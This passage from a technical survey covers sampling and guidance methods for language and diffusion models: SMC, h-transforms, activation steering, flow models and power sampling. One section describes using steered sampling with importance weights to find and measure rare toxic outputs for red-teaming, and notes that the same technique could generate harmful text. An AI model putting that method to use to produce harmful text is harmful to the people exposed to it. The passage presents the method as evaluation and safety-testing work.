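*C$^3$TG* (2025) rewrites text in a loop, accepting a rewrite only if it lowers an energy based on attribute classifiers. Since the energy can only fall and cannot go below zero, it must converge, though not necessarily to the minimum. Over 500 story prompts, the average energy fell from 1.00 to 0.18 in three rounds, with about four attempts per accepted rewrite. This is a good result for a descent method, but the loop is not a sampler, which would also have to accept some moves to less probable text.

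One could in principle add a Metropolis–Hastings test to a critique loop. The acceptance probability would have to include the probability that the critic makes the same critique of the new draft, and the probability that a rewrite prompted by that critique restores the old draft. Both are tiny when the critique has fixed a real mistake, so the chain would reject many good corrections unless the target probability rose enough to compensate.

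### Moving hidden activations

Gradients exist inside the network, where each layer represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. The simplest steering methods add one fixed vector to these activations at every step. Activation transport instead learns a map from the distribution of activations on one set of texts, such as toxic ones, to the distribution on another, such as harmless ones. Some versions fit a separate linear map to each activation, while others learn a more flexible transformation.

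*Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSteer, which learns a velocity field that moves activations typical of wordy reasoning towards the distribution typical of concise reasoning. Unlike a uniform shift, the size and direction of the change depend on the input. Across several reasoning benchmarks, FlowSteer produced more concise reasoning than uniform shifts did, while performing well on the tasks.

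A Schrödinger bridge is useful in such a method, as it is in unpaired translation, because the wordy and concise examples are usually unpaired. However, the bridge specifies the distribution of activations at its end, whereas the goal of control is to specify the distribution of finished text.

A network with fixed weights computes a single activation vector for each prefix, so the distribution that these methods move comes from pooling activations over many prefixes and prompts. Matching the pooled distribution to a target doesn't ensure the right prediction for any particular prefix. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.27 when one activation is −1 and 0.73 when it is +1. The activation is −1 on one of two equally common prompts and +1 on the other, but the desired behaviour requires the reverse. The pooled distribution already matches the target, so optimal transport changes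 nothing, and the model still answers both prompts with the wrong probabilities.

If the concise examples came mostly from easy questions, the map would also learn whatever else distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Better pairing would fix this, but other problems would remain. The exact next-token rule needs ratios of values, which similarity to the activations of concise examples does not provide. Each steered token also changes the prefix, so later activations may come from texts unlike any the map was trained on.

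Activation steering can still serve as a proposal for an exact method. If the intervention is a fixed function of the prefix, the steered network is an ordinary token-by-token model $q$ that gives its probabilities directly. Importance weighting or SMC can then correct samples from $q$ toward the original target, provided that $q$ gives positive probability to every text that has positive probability under the target. The steering then only needs to make good responses more common. Langevin methods that round vectors to tokens are harder to use this way, because the probability of producing a given text is an intractable integral.

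## Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a rough version of the whole response and refines it over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. This gives it much of what image diffusion has and token-by-token generation lacks.

### Filling in masked positions

A masked diffusion model starts from a response made entirely of mask symbols. In each round, a network reads the prompt and the partly masked response and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once. The sampler picks a few positions, draws a token for each, and keeps those tokens from then on. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B are two open models of this kind. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) reports that both models first fill the positions where the network's distribution has the lowest entropy,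 meaning that the probability is most concentrated on a few tokens.

Filling several positions per round saves time but causes an error, because the network predicts each position separately. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that has seen only "new york" and "san diego". If it fills both words in one round, it also writes "new diego" and "san york". In the two-token example, the first token is A with probability 0.8 and the second is y with probability 0.18. Drawing them independently raises the probability of Ay from 0.08 to 0.144, and the total probability of correct answers from 0.18 to 0.308. Filling one position per round avoids the error, and the order doesn't matter if the predictions are exact. For example, filling the second position first gives y with probability 0.18 and then A with probability 0.444, so the probability of Ay is still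 0.08.

The base distribution $p$ therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as on the network. When conditioned on a correct answer, the one-round sampler returns Ay 46.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the sampler that fills one position at a time.

During training, the network learns to restore a finished text in which a random share of the tokens has been masked. This masking is a true noising process, so a developer who wants to train a value model can mask a base-model response at random and label the result with the potential of the complete response, without running the generator again. The intermediate states also cover the whole response, so the sampler can fill in the last word before the first.

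A sampler can also guess the finished text in one step by drawing every remaining position from a single set of the network's predictions. The guess consists of real tokens, unlike the grey average of a black image and a white one, but the tokens may not fit together. From the fully masked state in the example, such guesses are correct 30.8% of the time, whereas the true value under one-at-a-time filling is 0.18. When only one mask is left, the guess has the right distribution.

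### Multiplying jump rates

In continuous time, masked diffusion is a jump process. The response stays unchanged for a random period, and then one position jumps from a mask to a token. Let $r_t(s, s')$ be the rate of jumping from state $s$ to state $s'$, so that the jump has probability $r_t(s,s')\,\delta$ over a short time $\delta$. With $h_t(s)$ as the value of a partly masked response, the h-transform multiplies each jump rate by the ratio of the values after and before the jump:

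$$r^*_t(s, s') = r_t(s, s')\,\frac{h_t(s')}{h_t(s)}.$$

Reversing the noising process leads to the same formula. *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes each generating rate as a noising rate times $q_t(s')/q_t(s)$, where $q_t$ is the distribution of noised text. A tilted target changes $q_t(s)$ to $q_t(s)\,h_t(s)/Z$. $Z$ cancels in the ratio, so tilting multiplies each generating rate by $h_t(s')/h_t(s)$, as above.

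Suppose each mask in the two-token example gets a token at rate $c$, and only Ay and Bx are correct. The first four jumps have these rates:

| Jump from the fully masked state | Base rate | Value after the jump | Tilted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position becomes A | 0.80$c$ | 0.100 | 0.444$c$ |
| First position becomes B | 0.20$c$ | 0.500 | 0.556$c$ |
| Second position becomes x | 0.82$c$ | 0.122 | 0.556$c$ |
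| Second position becomes y | 0.18$c$ | 0.444 | 0.444$c$ |

At each position, the rates still add up to $c$. With exact predictions, the tilt changes which tokens appear but not when or where. As with a fixed prompt, the start needs no correction, because every response begins fully masked.

Huang, Liang and colleagues show that in masked diffusion, a user can fix some of the words and have the model fill in the rest without adding bias. Fixing words can add bias if the noising process replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, because the network then treats any visible word as possibly corrupted and, early in generation, would give a fixed word almost no weight. For tasks where a position may hold any of several words, they first draw a permitted combination with its correct probability, computed from the masked model's own predictions, and then fill in the remaining positions.

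### From the theorem to a working sampler

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *D-DOIT*, prove that the h-transform is exact for masked diffusion in discrete rounds, with the frozen sampler's output as the base distribution. They keep this theorem apart from the sampler they run, which works as follows in each round:

1. Draw $M$ candidate next states, using one network pass.
2. Complete each candidate once, drawing all its remaining masks independently.
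3. Score the completions and choose a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\omega r/\beta)$, where $\omega$ sharpens the choice.

The independent draws in the second step bias the value estimates, and extra candidates do not remove that bias. Using one guess per candidate does less harm than it seems to, because extra candidates reduce the error it causes. Suppose the sampler has to fill the first position in the example, so that each guess draws only the second token and has the right distribution. The estimated value of a candidate is then 1 or 0 instead of 0.5 or 0.1, but a random choice among the candidates whose guesses were correct still picks A with the correct probability, 0.444. With nine candidates, every guess fails in 17% of runs. A random choice among the failures then picks A 88% of the time, which raises A's overall probability to 52%. With 52 candidates, this error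 practically disappears.

The sampler departs from the theorem in other ways too. It can draw candidates at a different temperature without correcting the weights. An optional last stage copies each unfinished response $K$ times and keeps the copy with the highest final reward, which changes the target in the same way as best-of-n. Wu and colleagues therefore state that the practical sampler is not guaranteed to reach the exact target.

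The experiments used DNA and proteins instead of text. In one task, a masked diffusion model generated 200-letter DNA sequences meant to be active in HepG2, a line of human liver cells. Other models predicted the DNA's activity and accessibility.

| Method | Median predicted activity | Predicted accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| SMC | 4.15 | 39.9% |
| Twisted diffusion sampler, a form of SMC | 4.58 | 40.0% |
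| D-DOIT, lower budget | 4.56 | 65.0% |
| Soft value-based decoding, similar time to the high budget | 6.04 | 39.8% |
| D-DOIT, high budget | 6.19 | 91.7% |

The lower budget used 1,970 network evaluations per sequence, and the high budget used 54,272. A second task required sequences that were active in one cell type and silent in others. Drawing 708 unguided sequences and keeping the best achieved much of the high-budget gain in about the same time. All these results measure reward, not how close the output came to the tilted distribution.

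#### Corrections by SMC

SMC can also be applied to diffusion language models, with partly masked responses as the particles, weighted the same way as prefixes. All particles finish in the same round, so the sampler never has to compare finished text with unfinished text. When a model cannot change a token after filling it in, resampling can also remove a bad token by discarding the particles that contain it. Huang, Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a bias in common guidance methods for discrete diffusion and used SMC to remove it.

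SMC corrects only the errors from guidance. It converges to a tilt of the base sampler's own distribution, so errors from filling several positions at once remain. In the example, SMC with a one-round base sampler would still return Ay 46.8% of the time, however many particles it used. SMC can still be useful. On a protein-design test that Wu and colleagues also used, the published success rate was 34.4% without guidance and 63.6% with SMC. D-DOIT reached 68.1%, but the comparison did not control for computation.

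### Reward gradients and masked text

Gradients from a reward model could steer all the masked positions together, but reward models take tokens as input, and a masked position has only a distribution over tokens. One remedy is to give the reward model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, but it was never trained on such averages. An earlier method called APS gives the reward model a sampled token and computes the gradient as if the input had been the average.

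Tejaswi and colleagues combine the two in EntRGi. For a position with distribution $q$ over $K$ tokens, the reward model receives

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{average}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy. If the network is nearly certain, the average already lies close to a real token. If it is unsure, the input moves towards the sampled token. In their analysis, the highest possible entropy was about 11, and they describe 4 to 6 as moderate to high. At those positions the input is therefore close to an even mixture, which is still not a real token. After a few gradient steps on the logits, the sampler fills positions from the changed distributions.

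The main test used Dream-7B with a reward model of 1.7 billion parameters. On RM-Bench prompts at temperature 0.7, the best of four responses averaged a reward of 5.70 with EntRGi, 5.45 with averaged embeddings, and 5.11 with APS or no guidance. On RewardBench-2, the difference between EntRGi (3.91) and averaged embeddings (3.95) was within the margin of error. The differences were much smaller when a separate model judged the responses. Its RM-Bench scores were 4.04 for EntRGi, 4.02 for both averaged embeddings and no guidance, and 4.00 for APS. EntRGi also raised the reward of LLaDA-8B, whose vocabulary only partly overlaps with that of the reward models.

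The judge's scores fell sharply when each round used more than four gradient steps. Nothing in those steps keeps the logits close to the base model's, so extra steps keep optimizing for reward without bringing the output closer to a tilted distribution.

### Choosing which position to fill next

A masked diffusion model also has to choose the order in which it fills positions. *DPRM* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the h-transform to this choice. It multiplies the base preference for filling a position, which usually reflects the model's confidence, by the average exponentiated reward of the responses that follow. Because almost every partial response is new, the method groups past decisions by progress and confidence and uses each group's average.

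The rule yields a tilted distribution if the network chooses the token for a given position deterministically, for example by always taking the most likely one. Bu and colleagues point out that it need not do so when the tokens are random, because the h-transform would then have to reweight the tokens as well. With exact predictions and one random token per round, the rule would have no effect. In the two-token example, filling the first position next has a value of 0.18, as before, and filling the second has the same value (0.82 × 0.122 + 0.18 × 0.444 = 0.18). Order can affect the result only if tokens are chosen deterministically, several are drawn at once, or the network makes errors. Even then it may not help. In this example, always taking the most likely token produces Ax whichever position is filled first.

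Real models leave more room for improvement. On the 1,319 GSM8K word problems, a masked model called PUMA solved 30.1% with confidence order and 34.5% with DPRM. With DPRM, the first number in the model's output appeared later, after more of the surrounding text. DPRM had also set the order during PUMA's training, so the gain does not come from inference alone. Adding DPRM to Prism, a search method for LLaDA-2.0-mini, raised accuracy on the same problems from 82.4% to 83.9%, but also increased the average number of network evaluations from 609 to 1,071.

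The order in which tokens are filled in can change the answer. When asked to count the traffic cones in a picture, the model LLaDA-V filled in the digit 1 first and answered 10. With DPRM, it filled in the word "cone" first and gave the correct count. DPRM raised accuracy on such counting questions by 9 percentage points, though this was only seven more correct answers. In a protein task, DPRM changed about 98% of the order decisions, but all 163 final outputs stayed the same.

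### Flows over vectors

Continuous flow models apply noise to vectors instead of tokens. In the flow language model (FLM) of Lee and colleagues, each token is a one-hot vector, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Training mixes the clean vectors $x_1$ with Gaussian noise $x_0$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network predicts the average clean vector $D_t(x_t)$. For a one-hot vector, this average is simply a list of token probabilities. Generation starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the velocity

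$$b_t(x) = \frac{D_t(x) - x}{1-t}$$

until $t = 1$, where the largest entry at each position determines the token. The network learns the same kind of position-by-position probabilities as in masked diffusion. But the sampler uses them only as a direction and never draws tokens from them independently. With small enough steps and exact predictions, the words therefore fit together. ELF, another flow model, works with embeddings from a separate text encoder. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, describe how it decodes them into tokens only in the last step.

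FLM's sampler adds no noise after the start, so the starting noise fully determines the text. The value of an intermediate state is therefore the potential of the one text it leads to, and it stays constant along the path. Every ratio in the h-transform equals 1, so the tilt changes only the distribution of the starting noise. A different velocity could also carry ordinary noise to the tilted distribution, as in the tilt-matching method of Potaptchik and colleagues, but adding reward gradients to the old velocity does not generally produce such a velocity.

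The deterministic path makes a good one-step guess possible. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to jump directly from any intermediate state to a later one. Given a Sudoku with 20 clues, it produced a valid solution in a single evaluation 40% of the time, while two distilled discrete diffusion models never did. A deterministic map cannot do this from a fully masked response, because that response is always the same state and the map would always send it to the same text.

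For reward guidance, the sampler scores the text at the end of the jump and moves the current vectors along the gradient of that score, so the reward model needs training only on clean text. With 1,024 steps, a classifier gave FLM's text an average probability of 0.94 of having the requested sentiment, compared with 0.87 for Duo and 0.61 for MDLM, two discrete diffusion models. FLM also scored highest on topic and safety, while MDLM scored slightly higher than FLM on grammaticality (0.255 to 0.240). The discrete models used a different guidance method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continuous vectors. Han and colleagues train a critic that predicts from ELF's intermediate embeddings whether the answer will pass a verifier. They use the critic's gradient to train the generator, but an inference-time sampler would need the same kind of value estimate.

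#### Guidance by a weaker model

Autoguidance, like classifier-free guidance, extrapolates from one prediction through another. The weaker prediction comes from a worse version of the same model:

$$b_{\text{guided}} = b_{\text{weak}} + \eta\,(b - b_{\text{weak}}).$$

Lee and colleagues made FLM's weak version by randomly switching off parts of the network. They judged the text by its perplexity under GPT-2 Large, where lower is better, and by the entropy of its word frequencies, which falls when the text is repetitive. With 1,024 steps on a dataset of news sentences, guidance at $\eta = 50$ lowered FLM's perplexity from 96.9 to 51.6. Entropy fell from 4.29 to 4.00, above 3.9, the level they treated as collapse. FLM remained stable at guidance scales up to 100, while Duo and MDLM failed at scales of 10 and above, with perplexities over 1,700.

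Lee and colleagues suggest that discrete guidance amplifies the errors from predicting positions separately. The guidance scales are also not directly comparable, because discrete guidance extrapolates log-probabilities, which makes differences grow exponentially. If the strong model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.6 and the weak model gives it 0.5, a scale of 10 raises it to 0.983. In FLM, the same scale moves that token's entry in the predicted vector from 0.6 to 1.5, which changes the direction of a small step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that FLM tolerates a stronger tilt, only a wider range of settings.

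Running a second model takes extra computation. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second model with a probe, a small network that makes its own weak prediction from an early layer of the frozen model. The probe adds about 2% to the model's computation. With the 652-million-parameter version of ELF, probe guidance lowered perplexity from 38 to 23 at the entropy of real web text. It also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter flow model's scores on multiple-choice questions, by 16.8 points on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions and 1.4 points on SIQA's questions about social situations. These tests used a scoring formula adapted to guidance.

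The probe experiments also suggest why autoguidance had been hard to apply to text. Dilip and colleagues tried weak versions of the model saved at different points in training. The only ones that worked were from early in training, when the model still repeated phrases, and all later ones made the text collapse. Guidance may therefore work by pushing the model away from repetition, much as it does in models that generate images as tokens. It uses no reward and has no stated target distribution, and Dilip and colleagues say the reasons it works are not fully understood.

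### A bridge between two collections of data

*Categorical Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (Ksenofontov and Korotin, 2025) applies the bridge to unpaired translation between two collections of discrete data, where finding it requires nontrivial optimisation. Every state from input to output is a complete sequence of categories. The reference process usually leaves each category unchanged and sometimes replaces it, so the bridge, which is the process closest to the reference that connects the two collections, keeps much of the input.

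The method alternates two operations. The first keeps the current pairs of start and end points and resamples the states between them from the reference process. The second fits a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Both operations preserve the start and end distributions, whereas the proportional fitting described earlier corrects one end at a time.

In the earlier particle example, half the particles start on the left and 70% must finish there. The bridge gives the left-to-left path a probability of 0.467, while pairing starts and ends at random gives it 0.35. With one intermediate time halfway through, successive rounds of the procedure raise the probability to 0.401, 0.427 and 0.441, and further rounds approach 0.467. Ksenofontov and Korotin prove that the procedure converges to the bridge on any finite set of states, even with a single intermediate time. *Geometry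 and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* states the result for end distributions and a reference process that give every state positive probability.

The practical version again predicts each position separately, so it loses some of the dependence between positions. Ksenofontov and Korotin tested it on turning images of male faces into female ones, with each image represented as a sequence of 256 codes from a list of 1,024. Its FID, a distance between sets of images, was 10.6, compared with 16.9 and 24.1 for two continuous bridge methods. Their method used 100 time steps, while the better of the other two used three. They did not test it on text.

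A discrete bridge is easier to learn when it starts from a single masked state. In *Minimal-Action Discrete Schrödinger Bridge Matching for Peptide Sequence Design*, Goel and Chatterjee (2026) generate short proteins this way. Their training loss is like that of masked diffusion, and training does not alternate between the two ends of the bridge. As with a fixed prompt, the solution is an h-transform of the reference process.

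They also give the exact counterpart of drift energy for jump processes. If steering multiplies a jump rate $r$ by $e^u$, that jump adds KL divergence at the rate

$$r\,(u e^u - e^u + 1)$$

per unit of time, averaged over the steered process. For small $u$ this is close to $r u^2/2$, the quadratic form familiar from diffusion. (Goel and Chatterjee simplify their general formula to $e^u - u - 1$, which belongs to the KL divergence in the opposite direction.) A fivefold increase in a jump rate contributes 4.05$r$ by the correct formula and 2.39$r$ by theirs.

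## Testing whether a sampler reached its target and whether that helped

Accuracy doesn't show whether a sampler reached its target, because a program that ignores the target can still give good answers, as one that always returns Bx does in the two-token example. Reaching the target doesn't show that the answers improved, because even a perfect sampler can give bad answers if its target is badly chosen, as the power distribution is in that example.

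### Tests against a known target

The most reliable test is to list every response, compute the target exactly, and compare it with a histogram of the sampler's output. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) does this with an invented model that answers "what is 2 + 2". The model plans with probability 0.4, and is then right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 55% of the time. At $\alpha = 4$, the power distribution puts 55% of its probability on planning, while sampling at temperature 1/4 plans 16.5% of the time. With few steps, a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that used low-temperature proposals stayed too close to those proposals. The paper's own sampler, described below, came closer to the target on a small budget.

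Golowich and colleagues built text tasks on which the target is known even though there are too many possible responses to list. Their base model is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target is the same network with a different prompt. The potential is a response's probability under the target divided by its probability under the base. The value of a prefix is the same ratio for the prefix, as with a tuned model and its base, and can be computed exactly by running the network once with each prompt. Sampling with the second prompt gives as many exact target samples as the test needs.

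To measure sampling error, they calculated the average log-probability of the tokens at each position under each prompt, then compared the averages for the sampler's output with those for the exact samples. This measure can miss errors. For example, if two responses have the same token probabilities under both prompts, it cannot detect that a sampler returns only one of them.

In the first experiment, the base and target prompts were identical, so ordinary sampling would have been exact. The researchers gave SMC misleading values that favoured another style, such as a news article, and reduced the distortion towards the end of the 64-token text. Across 50 distortions with 32 particles each, sampling error rose with the KL divergence of the true prefix distribution from the estimated one. In the second experiment, the values were exact and the target prompt varied. Error rose with the per-token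 KL divergence of the target from the base model, a stand-in for step-level coverage, which was too large to compute. These results support the choice of quantities in their SMC theorem but do not test its constants.

### Bounding the normalising constant from both sides

When exact samples are scarce, even one can help to test a sampler. Zhao and colleagues use it to bound $\log Z$ from above as well as below. Suppose a program can compute the sampler's probability $q(w)$ for any response. The average log importance weight then has a simple form under both the sampler and the target:

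$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(w)\Phi(w)}{q(w)}\right] = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\log\frac{p(w)\Phi(w)}{q(w)}\right] = \log Z + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,q).$$

The first average is a lower bound on $\log Z$ and the second is an upper bound. The gap between them is the sum of the two KL divergences. If $\log Z$ is known accurately from elsewhere, each equation also gives one of the divergences.

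In the two-token example, token-by-token tilting with the faulty estimate after A returns Ay 61.5% of the time. Its weights are 0.13 for Ay and 0.26 for Bx. The lower and upper bounds on $\log Z$ are −1.774 and −1.655, so $Z$ lies between 0.170 and 0.191. The true value of $Z$ is 0.18. The gap between the two bounds, 0.119, is the sum of the two divergences.

Averaging several weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds, though for the upper bound one of the draws must be an exact target sample. With two draws, the gap between them falls to 0.062. This gap also limits the error of a sampler that picks one of its two draws in proportion to weight, measured as the sum of the two KL divergences between its output and the target. That sum is 0.034.

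For SMC, the estimate of $Z$ is the product of the average particle weights at each step. In the earlier run with 1,000 particles, the average weight was 0.26 after the first token and 0.693 after the second, so the estimate is 0.18. The estimate is right on average, so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include an exact target sample among the particles and keep it through every resampling step. The gap between the bounds limits how far the response that SMC returns can be from the target, even though nobody can compute that response's probability under SMC.

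The exact sample must come from another source, such as a long run of rejection sampling or an infilling task. Golowich and colleagues point out that these bounds are guaranteed to be tight only if SMC is accurate. A narrow gap is therefore good evidence that SMC is accurate, but a wide gap leaves both $Z$ and the size of the sampling error uncertain.

#### What the weights alone can miss

Effective sample size is convenient because it needs no exact sample from the target, but it is a much weaker test. With the faulty estimate above, 1,000 weighted responses have an effective sample size of about 890. A sampler that always returns Bx gets the maximum of 1,000, because all its weights are equal. Its estimate of $Z$ is also perfectly stable, but it is 0.10 when the correct value is 0.18. Exact samples from the target would reveal the problem, because about 44% of them would be Ay, which this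 sampler never returns.

The same problem can occur even when the sampler gives every response a nonzero probability. If it returns Ay once in 10,000 draws and Bx otherwise, 99% of batches of 100 contain no Ay and have an effective sample size of 100. If one Ay appears, its weight is about 8,000 times that of a Bx, and the effective sample size drops to about 1. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that the sampler has reached every important part of the target.

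### Measuring rare harmful outputs

If the potential is 1 for responses that a classifier flags and 0 for all others, $Z$ is the probability that the base model produces a flagged response to a given prompt. If that probability is 1 in 200,000, a million ordinary draws would contain about five flagged responses, and the estimate of $Z$ would have a relative standard error of 45%. Steering makes flagged responses common, and the importance weights correct for the steering. In the two-token example, 100 weighted draws from the faulty sampler estimate $Z$ with a relative standard error of 3.5%. Ordinary sampling needs about 3,700 draws for the same precision.

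Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They looked for continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a" that a classifier considered more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one, and importance sampling from the base model usually found none. SMC with a learned value model eventually brought the two bounds close together. Using the value model in the proposal as well required orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no visible difference.

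For red-teaming, the search for a model's failures before others find them, the method provides both a failure rate and examples of failures in the proportions the model produces them. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the examples to train against harmful output, and acknowledge that someone with access to a model's weights could use the same technique to produce harmful text. The failure rate depends on the classifier's accuracy, and when real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them.

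They also used the KL formulas to compare training methods for single draws, without resampling. The toxicity target in this comparison weights each story by the classifier's probability that it is toxic. In the infilling task, the model writes 15 tokens that must lead into a given 10-token ending.

| Method | Toxic stories: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\Vert\pi^*)$ | Toxic stories: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\Vert q)$ | Infilling: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\Vert\pi^*)$ | Infilling: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\Vert q)$ |
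|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Bellman loss | 1.52 | 1.42 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| Network trained to imitate the target (DPG) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

PPO had the lowest divergence on toxic stories when averaged over its own output, which mainly penalises text that the target would rarely produce. It did worse when averaged over the target's output, which penalises leaving out text that the target would produce. The number of draws that importance weighting needs is roughly the exponential of this second divergence. For infilling, that is about 130 draws for DPG ($e^{4.90}$) and about 1.3 million for PPO ($e^{14.07}$).

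### Does a closer match give better answers?

Golowich and colleagues also ran SMC on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a Qwen2.5 model of about 1 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They compared SMC with 32 particles against best-of-32, running each method 100 times per problem. Both methods returned the response that the process reward model scored highest. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and the results were similar on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder US mathematics competition. Both methods generated the same number of responses, but SMC used more verifier computation because it also scored unfinished ones.

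The next experiment varied how sharply the process reward model separated good prefixes from bad ones on ten MATH-500 problems, with SMC returning a random final particle. Accuracy was often higher when the chi-square divergence between the true and estimated prefix distributions was larger, the opposite of what one would expect if better sampling improved answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more incorrect partial solutions but also some correct ones, which worsens the match to the target but matters less for accuracy because one correct solution is enough to solve a problem.

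The two-token example shows the same effect with two particles and the base model as the proposal. With exact values, SMC returns a correct answer 36.9% of the time. Lowering the estimate after A from 0.1 to 0.001 raises accuracy to 39.1%, because SMC nearly always drops A when it also has B. But the chi-square divergence rises from 0 to 24, and Ay becomes much too rare.

### Power sampling

To sample approximately from the power distribution, Karan and Du build the response in blocks of 192 tokens. For each new block, the sampler does the following:

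1. Extend the text by one block, sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block, again at temperature $1/\alpha$.
3. Accept or reject the rewrite with a Metropolis–Hastings test, and repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.

The test simplifies because the proposal already raises each next-token probability to the power $\alpha$. Let $S(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)^\alpha$ be the constant that renormalises these powers after prefix $s$. The powers cancel, and the acceptance probability is

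$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\prod_t S(s'_t)}{\prod_t S(s_t)}\right\},$$

where the products cover the prefixes before each rewritten token in the new and old texts. $S$ is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token, so the chain favours rewrites along which the model is confident. At $\alpha = 2$ in the two-token example, $S$ is 0.82 after A and 0.5 after B. The chain always accepts a change from B to A and accepts the reverse 61% of the time. This turns low temperature's 94.1% for A into the power distribution's 96.3%.

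Before the last block, the chain targets $p(s)^\alpha$ for the text so far. This target omits the lookahead factor in the true prefix probability. Later stages can correct the error by rewriting earlier blocks, but ten steps per block do not guarantee that they will.

Karan and Du used $\alpha = 4$ and compared the method with training on MATH problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks.

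| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

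Low temperature alone provides 62% to 77% of power sampling's gain over the base model in these six rows. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO is on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where the GRPO-trained model did worse than its base model. Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was more likely than GRPO to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

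Accuracy stopped improving after about ten rewrites per block, but this is not evidence that the chain had reached the power distribution. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a response of 679 tokens. Their formula approximates a sum over stages. At this length there are only four stages, and adding them directly gives about 13.5 times as many tokens.

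#### Faster and better-placed rewrites

Ji and colleagues replace the chain with the exact next-token rule and estimate the lookahead factor from rollouts. The factor is the average of $p^{\alpha-1}$ over the base model's continuations. They consider the eight most likely candidate tokens, generate eight rollouts for each, and correct for the bias from dividing one noisy estimate by another. The estimates remain noisy because one rollout usually dominates the average. At $\alpha = 4$, a rollout with a log-probability of −40 counts about 3 million times as much as one with −45.

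On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per prompt instead of 2.5, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 74.8% for the chain. A majority vote over 16 ordinary responses did better than both, at 78.9%. With Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, the rollout method scored 79.3% and the chain 56.7%, although both had the same target, the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$. Two samplers that reach the same target have the same expected accuracy, so a difference this large means at least one was far from it, though the higher score doesn't show which was closer.

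*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* keeps the chain but changes where the rewrites start. Random positions rarely fall on the early choices that fix the approach, so the paper finds these choices from jumps in the entropy of the next-token distribution. It adjusts the acceptance test to keep the target the same. When rewrites started from positions in the top tenth of entropy jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the bottom tenth. In an idealised tree with $k$ decisions per response, the number of steps needed grows with $k$ instead of with the length of the response.

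This variant scored higher than uniformly placed rewrites in all 20 combinations of five models (up to 8 billion parameters) and four benchmarks, by between 0.1 and 5.9 percentage points. The chain was also compared with best-of-n on two models and three benchmarks. Best-of-n used at least as many tokens as the chain and chose the response with the highest average log-probability. The chain beat best-of-n from ordinary samples in all six cases, and best-of-n from low-temperature samples in five.

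SMC can also target the power distribution, as Power-SMC does. In a comparison by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, Power-SMC scored 71.6% on MATH-500 and 68.3% on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B. Their own reward-guided sampler reached 94% on 82 HumanEval tasks with about 144,000 tokens per task, while best-of-n levelled off at 73%. Part of that gap is due to the extra information their sampler got from running unit tests, since best-of-n ranked programs only by log-probability.

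#### Mixed results on AIME

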